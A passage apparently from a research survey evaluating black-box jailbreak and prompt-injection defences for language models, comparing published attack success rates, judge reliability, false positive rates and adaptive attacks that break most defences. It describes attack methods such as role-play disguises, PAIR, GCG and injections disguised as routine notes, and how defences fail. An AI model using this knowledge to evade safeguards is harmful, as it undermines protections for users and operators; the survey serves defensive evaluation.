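| Full DoubtProbe | 3.3 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The structural branch stopped nearly all the code-like prompts, including the hardest kind, which almost always worked on the undefended model. It did almost nothing against role play. The semantic branch was much better against PAIR, and adding the structural branch made no difference there. On average, the semantic branch alone did as well as Goal Prioritization, the plain instruction to put safety before helpfulness, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests.

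Role play accounts for about five-sixths of the 3.3% that remains. Some of these cases may not be very harmful. Yin and colleagues give one example, a plain question about using AI-written messages to reach undecided voters, which many people would consider legitimate.

The full system also did better on role play than the two branches can explain separately. The structural branch alone lowered the ASR by 0.5 percentage points and the semantic branch by 10.2, so blocking whatever either one blocks should lower it by at most 10.7, but the full system lowered it by 17.9. This is probably because the semantic branch isn't fully independent in the full system. Under its published instructions, it receives the rebuilt request as well as the original and must block the prompt if the rebuilt version hides or softens a harmful goal. If so, the rebuilt request is useful for more than spotting lost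 details.

DoubtProbe increased waiting time by only 5% in a test with ten prompts. But it makes four extra calls to a large model for every prompt, so it would raise computing costs by much more than 5%. It also worked with Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen2.5-72B, cutting the average ASR from 38.7% to 4.4%, though the FPR rose to 4.6%. Attackers who could revise their prompts against DoubtProbe succeeded more often than the prompts in these static sets did.

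### Can a disguise mislead the interpreter?

The main objection to all these defences is that the model restating the prompt reads the same text as the target model and can make the same mistake. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, found strong evidence for this in IA. They used 100 harmful requests and attacked three models with PAIR and with a random search of up to 200 attempts. They also trained each model to state the intent behind a prompt before answering, a method they call Intent-FT. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

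| Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, IA | PAIR, Intent-FT | Random search, no defence | Random search, IA | Random search, Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 32 | 19 | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99 | 89 | 22 | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98 | 60 | 40 | 63 | 48 | 0 |

IA often failed to state the hidden harm, and the model then answered in the tone the attacker had set. Yet IA completely stopped DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, on all three models. It had also looked nearly perfect on three of the four models in the static tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. SAID's own results come only from static attacks, so it may also do worse against adaptive ones. Unlike IA, SAID judges the summary without the original prompt in view, so a model that has correctly stated a harmful intent is less likely to go along with the disguise anyway. But if the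 summary misses the harm, only the target model's own refusal can stop the attack.

Intent-FT shows that models can learn to interpret disguised prompts better. A stronger model was given 100 disguised requests with their plain versions and explained how to get from one to the other. Yeo and colleagues trained models on these explanations, mixed with at least five times as many harmless examples. When they gave the trained models' statements of intent to the untrained models, most of the PAIR prompts that had worked before failed on Llama, and almost all failed on GPT-4.1 mini. So the main weakness for those two models was recognising the intent. Qwen improved less, so it seems to have trouble acting on the intent as well. Intent-FT changes the model's weights, which means it isn't a black-box defence, and PAIR still succeeded on 19–40% of requests against the trained models.

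Yin and colleagues accept that a disguise may mislead the model that writes the summary, but argue that the mistake will be detectable. If the summary misses the harmful part, so will the rebuilt request, and the comparison will reveal the gap. DoubtProbe is therefore more likely to block a disguise that is harder to interpret.

This works only if the disguise causes something to go missing from the summary or the rebuilt request, and both can preserve the content of a fluent prompt. In one of the failures Yin and colleagues describe, a PAIR prompt asked for a thriller scene detailing how a character illegally disposes of sensitive materials. The summary and the rebuilt request kept the story, the goal and the illegality, so the structural branch found nothing wrong. The semantic branch also let the prompt through, because it looked like a request for fiction, and the target model described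 a concrete procedure. The ablation shows the same weakness, as the structural branch alone barely affected role play and stopped only about a quarter of the PAIR prompts that would otherwise have worked.

So the reply holds for code and other complicated constructions, but not for a disguise that is easy to paraphrase. An attacker who knows about the comparison has an incentive to write simply. The model that makes the comparison also reads the attacker's text, so a prompt might mislead it directly.

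SAID would handle the thriller differently, because it tells the model to ignore the story. The summary might then be a plain request for a way to dispose of something illegally, which the model would probably refuse even if the user were a novelist who wanted a convincing scene. Restating a prompt can reveal what the user is asking for, but not why, and in borderline cases like this one the harm may depend on the reason.

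### Reading the intent from the answer

A defence can also work backwards from the answer, which the attacker controls less directly than the prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, proposed the following method:

1. The target model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. Another model reads only the answer and guesses what request led to it. If several requests are plausible, it gives the most harmful one.
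3. The target model responds to the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise it releases the original answer.

On Vicuna-13B, Backtranslation cut PAIR's success rate from 92% to 6% when the prompts were fixed in advance. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended system, it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 98% against SmoothLLM and 96% against paraphrasing. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, and Wang, Bai and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave it the maximum score for harm. Backtranslation roughly doubled the time per answer on ordinary prompts, but stopping step 3 after 20 tokens reduced the increase to about 20%.

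A bad guess in step 2 can make Backtranslation refuse a harmless prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore compute the average log-probability of the original answer's first tokens given the guessed request. If this falls below a threshold, they discard the guess and release the answer. The filter needs token probabilities, so they used it only on open models. An attacker could benefit from making the answer hard to interpret, because this filter releases the answer when the guess doesn't fit, whereas DoubtProbe blocks a prompt when the restatement doesn't match. Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on attacks that use ciphers.

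SENTINEL, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reactivating Alignment*, uses the prompt and the answer together. It looks for parts of the prompt that match the answer in meaning, on the theory that a harmful answer will resemble the real request more than the disguise around it. It repeats this check as the model writes, in four steps:

1. It divides the prompt and the answer so far into short overlapping windows of text, and represents each window by the average of the model's final-layer activations.
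2. It gives each window a weight, with high weights for windows that match across the prompt and the answer.
3. It uses the weights to remove less relevant words, which leaves several shortened versions of the text.
4. It measures how strongly these versions activate the model's internal signal for refusal, and stops the answer if the average is above a threshold.

In step 2, SENTINEL chooses the weights p for the prompt and q for the answer, each adding up to 1, that minimise

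pᵀD_pa q − α(pᵀD_pp p + qᵀD_aa q)

where D_pa contains the distances in meaning between prompt windows and answer windows. D_pp and D_aa contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. The first term favours close matches. The second, controlled by α, keeps all the weight from going to a single pair of windows.

Steps 1 and 4 read activations, so SENTINEL isn't a black-box defence, even though its designers describe it as "plug-and-play". Only someone who hosts the model can use it. A firm with API access could replace the activations with a separate embedding model and the refusal signal with a guard model, but the published results wouldn't apply to that version.

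On four open models, SENTINEL kept the success rates of seven attacks between 0% and 7.3%. It wrongly refused 2–3% of ordinary requests and 21–34% of those in OR-Bench, where the rate was 2–16% with no defence. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to Vicuna-7B, who tried to make SENTINEL give low weights to the words that reveal the intent. Lowering those weights tended to make the answers drift off topic or turn into gibberish, and forcing the answers to stay on topic restored the high weights. The success rate was at most 6.7% in either case.

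This supports the idea that a useful answer reveals the request, but the attack may not have been very strong. The version based on GCG succeeded 3–4% of the time, while ordinary GCG prompts succeeded 6% of the time against the same defended model. An attacker who makes good use of knowledge of a defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it.

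## Can the published scores of different defences be compared?

Published scores usually can't be compared directly, because even scores for the same defence can conflict. Liu and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over several altered copies of a prompt, wrongly refused 3–9% of harmless requests. Yin and colleagues found that it wrongly refused 95–98%, and that the guard model Llama Guard 3 led to refusals on 83% of AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, rates too high for a public service.

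### Why do the false positive rates conflict?

A third test of SmoothLLM, by Wang and colleagues, helps narrow down the cause. They don't report its exact rate, but they do report the highest rate among the defences they tested.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of SmoothLLM | 3–9% | At most 8.3% (AlpacaEval) and 22.1% (OR-Bench) | 95.0% (AlpacaEval) and 97.8% (OR-Bench) |
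| Harmless requests | XSTest | AlpacaEval, OR-Bench | AlpacaEval, OR-Bench |
| Target model | Five, from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| SmoothLLM settings | Not stated | 10% of characters changed | Not stated |
| What counts as a false positive | The system treats a safe request as harmful | The defence flags or blocks the request | The final answer gives no useful help |

The choice of test set can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues took their harmless requests from the same two sources as Yin and colleagues, and XSTest should cause more false positives than AlpacaEval.

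Different definitions of a refusal probably explain little of the difference between the scores. SmoothLLM can produce confused answers, which Yin and colleagues might count as refusals and the others might not. But Liu and colleagues rated the quality of its answers at 65–70%, so most of them must have been of some use. The judge that Yin and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doesn't seem too strict either. Its labels matched human labels on about 90% of 400 responses, and it labelled almost no responses as refusals when the target model had no defence.

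The target models differ in all three tests and could be a cause, but the implementation is a likelier one. SmoothLLM's usual keyword check counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, including every helpful answer to a harmless question. This is harmless in the original design, because SmoothLLM returns one of the answers in the majority. But Yin and colleagues tested every defence as a filter that either passes or blocks a request. If their version blocked a request whenever most answers looked like jailbreaks, it would block nearly everything the model was willing to answer. That would produce the very high FPR and the average ASR of 0.4% that they report. They don't describe their version in enough detail to confirm this.

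The Llama Guard 3 result also looks like a fault in the test. The guard blocked more of AlpacaEval's everyday instructions (83%) than of OR-Bench's borderline ones (78%). It cut the success rate of random-search attacks from 83% to 36%, so it stopped a smaller share of the attacks that would have succeeded than of the everyday instructions. In the guard comparison by Yang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 97.5 on a set that seems to be half harmful. A guard that flagged 80% of the harmless half couldn't have scored above about 71. Yin and colleagues ran the Llama Guard models through an outside API. Llama Guard 4 blocked only 10% of AlpacaEval through the same API, so the problem may lie in how they called the older versions or read their verdicts.

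### How much depends on the judge?

Different judges can score the same answers very differently. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four models under five attacks. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and is harder to judge because it leaves out refusals. Five of the judges are methods for prompting a general language model, and Mu ran them on the same model so that only the methods would differ. The sixth, HarmBench's judge, is a trained classifier.

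JADES, which splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT, which gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 on the first set (81.2) and agreed with people on 85.5% of the second. Mu's published rates imply these counts for the second set, in which people had labelled 73 answers as successful jailbreaks:

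| Judge | Answers called successful | Correct | Wrong | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

JailbreakBench's judge would give an ASR of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the successful attacks it misses partly offset the failed attacks it counts as successes. These errors wouldn't cancel out for a strong defence, which leaves few successes to miss. The judge wrongly counted 30 of the 257 failed attacks (12%) as successes, and at that rate a perfect defence would appear to have an ASR of 12%. The real error would usually be smaller, since a strong defence mostly produces refusals, which are easier to recognise.

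The JADES and JailMeter teams each created one of the six judges and one of the two sets, so each set might favour its creators' definition of success. But JADES also came first on the JailMeter team's set, so this probably doesn't explain its lead.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

expected ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

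where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first system, its ASR comes out at 46%. If they are 0.90 and 0.30 for the second, its ASR comes out at 60%. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on each.

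A judge may also do much worse on the strange answers that attacks produce. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had scored as harmful. Human raters considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges were often little more accurate than chance. These results overstate how unreliable judges are in general, because the first judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the collection. Judge errors are still a serious problem when measuring attacks that generate thousands of answers and keep the one that scores highest, since this tends to select answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

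Scores from the oldest kind of judge, which only looks for refusal phrases, can be almost meaningless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword check, but 2.7% according to a model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Of the 50 answers from Vicuna that they reviewed, 31 just translated the request back into English. No simple correction would fix such scores, because the judges also rank the attacks differently. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack 62.7% and the story-based attack DeepInception 0%, while the StrongREJECT-style judge gave them 2.7% and 37.3%.

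### How many tries does the attacker get?

An ASR is usually the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves at least once, so it rises with the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2. None succeeded on the first try, but after 100 tries each, half had produced an answer that the StrongREJECT-style judge classified as harmful. The number of tries can also change which attack looks strongest. Against Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers and DeepInception only one. When each could generate at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 percentage points. The second test also gave the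 rewriting attack one search instead of five, so the number of answers may not be the only cause.

A defence's attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed per goal. A defence that lets through 5% of single attempts may be weaker than one that fails on 10% of goals after 50 attempts at each.

### What can a small sample show?

A defence that stops all of 100 independent attacks could still have a true ASR as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, the probability of seeing no successes is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 50 attacks, the limit is about 6%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts against a defence with a true ASR of 3% would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

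DoubtProbe had an ASR of 0% on six sets of 100 attack prompts. The 600 prompts aren't independent trials, because the sets mostly disguise the same harmful goals and the prompts within a set often share a method. One set also had an ASR of 0% without any defence, so it couldn't show whether DoubtProbe helps.

Small differences between defences are also uncertain. Against PAIR on GPT-4, KG-DF had an ASR of 0% and Self-Reminder had 4%. If each figure comes from 100 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Random variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers need several runs to measure this variation.

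### What does a false positive rate mean in practice?

An FPR of 2% sounds low, but most requests to a public service are harmless. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

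Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged requests, or about 4%, are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, about 98% of the requests flagged by the same filter would be harmful. For half the flagged requests in live use to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

What the operator does with a flag therefore matters. Refusing every flagged request would turn away 22 harmless users for each harmful one, and suspending their accounts would be much worse. Sending flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check could be reasonable, since that check would examine only 2% of the traffic.

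### Why isn't the attack success rate enough?

SmoothLLM had the lowest average ASR of the defences that Yin and colleagues tested, so a ranking by ASR alone would put it first despite its FPR of 96%. A defence with a low FPR can still make answers worse. Liu and colleagues found that SmoothLLM refused only 6% of harmless requests on GPT-4, but lowered the quality of answers from 82% to 65%. Most of that loss must come from worse answers, which the FPR doesn't measure.

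The ASR of the undefended model matters just as much. With the first version of Llama Guard checking answers, Wang and colleagues measured an average ASR of 22.5% on Llama-3-8B and 50.3% on Vicuna-13B. Without the guard, the rates were 23.7% and 64.9%, so it blocked only 5% of the successful attacks on Llama 3 and 22% of those on Vicuna. The lower ASR on Llama 3 was mostly due to that model's own safety training.

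Published delays are no easier to compare. SmoothLLM made answers take about 14 times as long in the test by Yin and colleagues, who sent requests to the model one at a time. In the test by Liu and colleagues, SmoothLLM took only 0.6 seconds longer than Self-Reminder, which makes no extra calls to the model. They may have processed SmoothLLM's copies of the prompt in parallel or used fewer of them, but they don't say.

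### What does a paper need to report?

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a score measures and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for equal numbers of tries. Together with the conflicts above, this suggests that a paper should report at least:

- the target model's version and settings, and its ASR, FPR and answer quality with no defence
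- the defence's version, settings and threshold, and the rule that turns its output into a refusal
- the source of the attack prompts, the number of separate goals, the tries allowed for each, and the ASR for each attack as well as the average
- the definitions of a successful attack and of a refusal, with the judge's instructions and cut-off score
- the judge's error rates against human labels, including on answers from the defended system
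- the FPR on both everyday and borderline requests, and the quality of the answers that the defence releases
- the number of prompts behind each percentage, with a margin of error and the variation between runs
- the added delay and number of model calls, with the hardware and whether the calls ran in parallel

Publishing the models' answers, with dangerous details removed, would also help. Other researchers could then score them with a different judge, or find out why a defence had refused 95% of ordinary requests.

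## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Most defences do much worse against an attacker who adapts to them. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences adaptively, most failed at least 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. However, only two of the twelve tests were about jailbreaks, so the result is limited direct evidence about black-box jailbreak defences.

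### Why assume that the attacker knows the design?

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it leaks, but a key is easy to change. Security researchers have tested systems ever since on the assumption that the attacker knows everything except the key.

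The case for assuming that the attacker knows the defence is at least as strong for jailbreak defences as it is in cryptography. Many jailbreak defences come from published papers, and few have a secret component that works like a cryptographic key. A firm could hide the wording of a safety prompt or the threshold of a filter, but an attacker who sees which prompts fail gradually learns about both.

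Assuming that the attacker knows the defence also makes a test more informative, because a defence that survives an informed attacker should survive an uninformed one, but one that survives an uninformed attacker may still fail against an informed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, whereas the defender has to show that there is none.

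### How defences for image classifiers failed

Machine-learning researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to mislabel them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods of detecting such images against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew how it was trained but had no access to the finished detector, and the third knew everything about it.

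One defence taught a classifier of handwritten digits to recognise altered images as a separate category. It caught 98.5% of the images that an attacker unaware of the defence had made to fool the undefended classifier. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion. Against fully informed attackers, five of the ten methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple images. Less informed attackers could also succeed by training their own copy of a detector and developing their attacks against it.

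Athalye and colleagues explained one common reason for such failures. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient towards a mistake. A defence can spoil the gradient, for instance by altering the image at random, and the attack then stalls even though the mistakes are still there. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on this effect. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, by averaging over the randomness or by approximating steps that had no usable gradient. SmoothLLM's random typing errors could make tests of that defence misleading in the same way.

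Adversarial training was an exception, because the results its designers had reported held up. It generates new attacks throughout training and teaches the classifier to resist them. But the classifier still labelled only 47% of attacked images correctly.

By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The original teams had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, and many targeted only the one or two components that mattered. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

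The problem remains unsolved for images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Replayed, generic and tailored attacks

Papers on jailbreak defences report three kinds of test, and they often call both the second and the third "adaptive":

| Test | What the attacker does | Example |
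|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends prompts written earlier, often for another model | Stored PAIR prompts against DoubtProbe |
| Generic live attack | Runs an existing attack on the defended system and revises each prompt after seeing the result | TAP and X-Teaming against SelfGrader |
| Tailored attack | Changes the attack itself to exploit the defence's design | GCG modified to search with FJD's detector in place |

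The choice of test can greatly change the result. PAIR did far better against Backtranslation when it could revise its prompts than when researchers replayed old ones, even though neither test used knowledge of how Backtranslation works.

A tailored attack can also be too weak to test a defence properly. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims and describes a case involving Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes the model's training. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation, and it then succeeded 100% of the time against both released models.

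Athalye and colleagues suggest two checks for a faulty attack. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with less, and an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed. If either condition fails, the attack needs more work before anyone concludes that the defence is effective.

### How Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* uses four kinds of attacker, all of which propose a prompt, get feedback, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. Carlini, Tramèr and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations wrote the paper.

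| Attacker | How it works | Feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Runs GCG on the defended model | The model's gradients and loss | GCG's usual settings, about 256,000 queries |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model without safety training learns from its own attempts | The model's replies and a score designed for each defence | 32 sessions of five attempts per sample |
| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new versions of earlier attempts | Replies, a rating from 1 to 10 and, for filters, the filter's verdict and confidence | 800 queries per scenario |
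| People | More than 500 participants compete for $20,000 in prizes | A live view of the model's reasoning and actions, then a verdict | No fixed limit |

These attackers also differed in what they knew about the defences. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methodology section of the paper that introduced each defence, while the human participants didn't know there might be a defence.

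Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of attacks run on a GPU cluster doesn't offer real security. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the attackers hadn't exploited flaws in the scoring.

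### What the attacks achieved

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents (models that can take actions such as sending email). An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack template, which allows a comparison for eight of the defences. All figures are percentages, and those for defences that can be added to any model are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

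| Defence | What it does | Tested on | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | – | 96–98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | Jailbreaks | – | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Injection | – | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | Injection | 5 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special tokens | Injection | 28 | 99 |
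| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Injection | 21 | 95 |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text | Injection | 15 | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Injection | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Injection | 28 | 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Injection | 0 | 71 |
| MELON | Reruns the model on a different task and compares its actions | Injection | 0 | 89 |
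| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Injection | – | Bypassed in every case |

RPO (robust prompt optimisation) is the most relevant of these to black-box jailbreak defence. Its designers used gradients to find a safety prompt that blocks a collection of known and automatically generated attacks. The prompt is ordinary text that a firm could add to any model's input. On HarmBench, the gradient attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt-based defences.

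The choice of model made as much difference as the choice of filter. When there was no defence, the search attack succeeded in every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in only 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini. Gemini with PIGuard, the most resistant filter, was about as vulnerable as GPT-5 Mini with no defence. The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so every defence would have received a perfect score in a static test on that model.

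PIGuard also cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. Gemini did equally badly with the Protect AI Detector, which stopped far fewer attacks.

Tests of MELON provide a rare measure of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 95% of the time when it had MELON's paper and code, and still succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, so the attacker's lack of knowledge helped the defender only a little.

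A short test could have missed some of these failures. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker made almost no progress at first. It then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that got past the defence.

### People against automated search

On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack had tried, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because up to about 500 people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

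Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, at most 2.4% succeeded on any model, counting only those where the agent also finished the user's own task. These rates are a poor measure of a defence's strength because they combine attempts by experts and beginners. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% on the same task without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

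### How far does this carry over to jailbreaks?

RPO's failure is strong evidence against defences that only add a safety instruction, such as Self-Reminder. KG-DF also adds text, but it makes the target model judge the request before answering, and nobody has published an attack designed for that step. Nasr and colleagues didn't test KG-DF, SAID or Prefix Probing.

The filter results are harder to apply to jailbreaks. An injection filter has to recognise an instruction from the wrong source, even if the instruction is harmless. Many of the successful injections looked like routine administrative notes. A jailbreak has to convey a harmful request clearly enough for the target model to answer it, which gives a guard model such as WildGuard something more definite to detect. A 90% ASR against injection filters therefore doesn't imply the same ASR against guards that detect harm.

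The search attack also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. That matters less for filters with public weights, because an attacker can run them privately. In other respects, a jailbreaker gets better feedback than someone who plants an injection, because the jailbreaker is the user and reads every reply.

Other studies had similar results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, designed an attack for each of eight defences, with full access to the agent and the defence. On small models, every attack succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases. Protect AI's detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the tailored ones on one model and 10% on the other. The defences also included paraphrasing and a perplexity filter, and fluent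 text beat the filter. There is also some evidence from jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues ran TAP live against a system protected by Prompt Guard, 93% of TAP's prompts got past the filter.

The near-zero attack success rates in static tests of KG-DF and SAID are therefore weak evidence of how often an adaptive attacker could succeed, although that rate could be well below 90%. Prefix Probing looks more vulnerable, since even generic jailbreaks tend to lower its score.

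Some prompt injection defences avoid the problem by fixing an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their tests because their attack would almost always fail against them. This approach suits only a limited set of tasks, and a jailbreak defence can't use it because the untrusted text is the user's request.

### DoubtProbe under live attack

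DoubtProbe, which rebuilds a request from a summary and looks for missing content, is one of the few recent black-box jailbreak defences with published live tests. Yin and colleagues ran three generic attacks on 100 harmful goals, with Qwen2.5-72B as the target:

| Attack | Model that writes or revises the prompts | Main settings | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | GPT-4o | Up to 1,000 queries | 4% |
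| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 20 parallel searches of five rounds | 10% |
| AutoDAN-GA | GPT-4o | Eight prompts at a time, up to 100 rounds | 22% |

Running PAIR live seems to have doubled its success rate from the 4.9% achieved by stored prompts, but the comparison is weak. There were only 82 stored prompts, and chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in five. The two tests also counted successes differently. PAIR normally requires a score of 10 out of 10, and by that rule the live ASR would have been zero. Yin and colleagues lowered the requirement to 9 after reading some of the answers, because answers with that score already contained harmful material.

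AutoDAN-GA's 22% success rate is clearer evidence of a weakness. This attack repeatedly combines and rewrites its most successful prompts, and a prompt counted as successful only if DoubtProbe let it through and a judge found that the target had answered it. Yin and colleagues give no success rates for the same live attacks without DoubtProbe, so it isn't clear how many the defence stopped.

None of the three attacks was designed to target DoubtProbe. A tailored attack could exploit DoubtProbe's known weakness against prompts that are easy to summarise, so the attack success rate could be well above 22%.

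### Can a defence mislead the attacker?

Automated attacks need to know which attempts have failed, and a plain refusal tells them. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, designed a defence called ProAct that gives the attacker false information instead:

1. A model checks whether the target model has refused. If it hasn't, the user gets its answer as usual.
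2. If it has, a second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a decoy, a reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. Many decoys present meaningless encoded text as if it were detailed instructions.
3. A third model judges whether the decoy looks harmful. If it doesn't, the second model revises it, up to a set number of attempts.

If the decoy convinces the attacker's own judge, the attack stops early and reports a success. Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six target models with four automated attacks. These are the average success rates over the six models on HarmBench, in percent:

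| Attack | ASR, no added defence | ASR, ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 28 | 1 |
| TAP | 36 | 2 |
| DAGR | 76 | 18 |
| X-Teaming | 86 | 33 |

ProAct was less effective against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, and some results were much worse than the average. On AIR-Bench, a set of requests based on regulations and company policies, X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time against Qwen2.5-32B. Testing on a small sample also understated X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-OSS, which was 11% on 100 AIR-Bench requests but 30% on the full set of 3,817.

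On AIR-Bench, an average of 69% of the successful defences came from decoys that misled the attacker's judge. But GPT-4.1 mini was normally both the attacker's model and the model behind ProAct, which probably made the judge easier to predict. The decoys also misled GPT-5, which gave a sample of them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request. The published attack success rates come from the attack programs' own reports. A misled program would report a decoy as a success, so the rates depend on how the researchers excluded decoys, which they don't describe.

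Zhao and colleagues also tried to show that refusals help attackers. They took 100 PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter and found that 12% had succeeded by the first round, 36% by the third and all by the fifth. The final figure had to be 100%, because the sample contained only successful attacks. Some of the rise would also occur if PAIR learned nothing from the refusals, because each round gives it another try.

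All four attacks were generic. An attacker who knew about the decoys could check whether the encoded text meant anything before stopping, and anyone who wanted to use the instructions would soon find that they were useless. Zhao and colleagues did not test either case.

ProAct did not change scores on an instruction-following test, as expected, since it acts only after the model refuses. But if the model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the user would get a fake answer that looks dangerous, which is worse than an honest refusal.

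### Are these attackers realistic?

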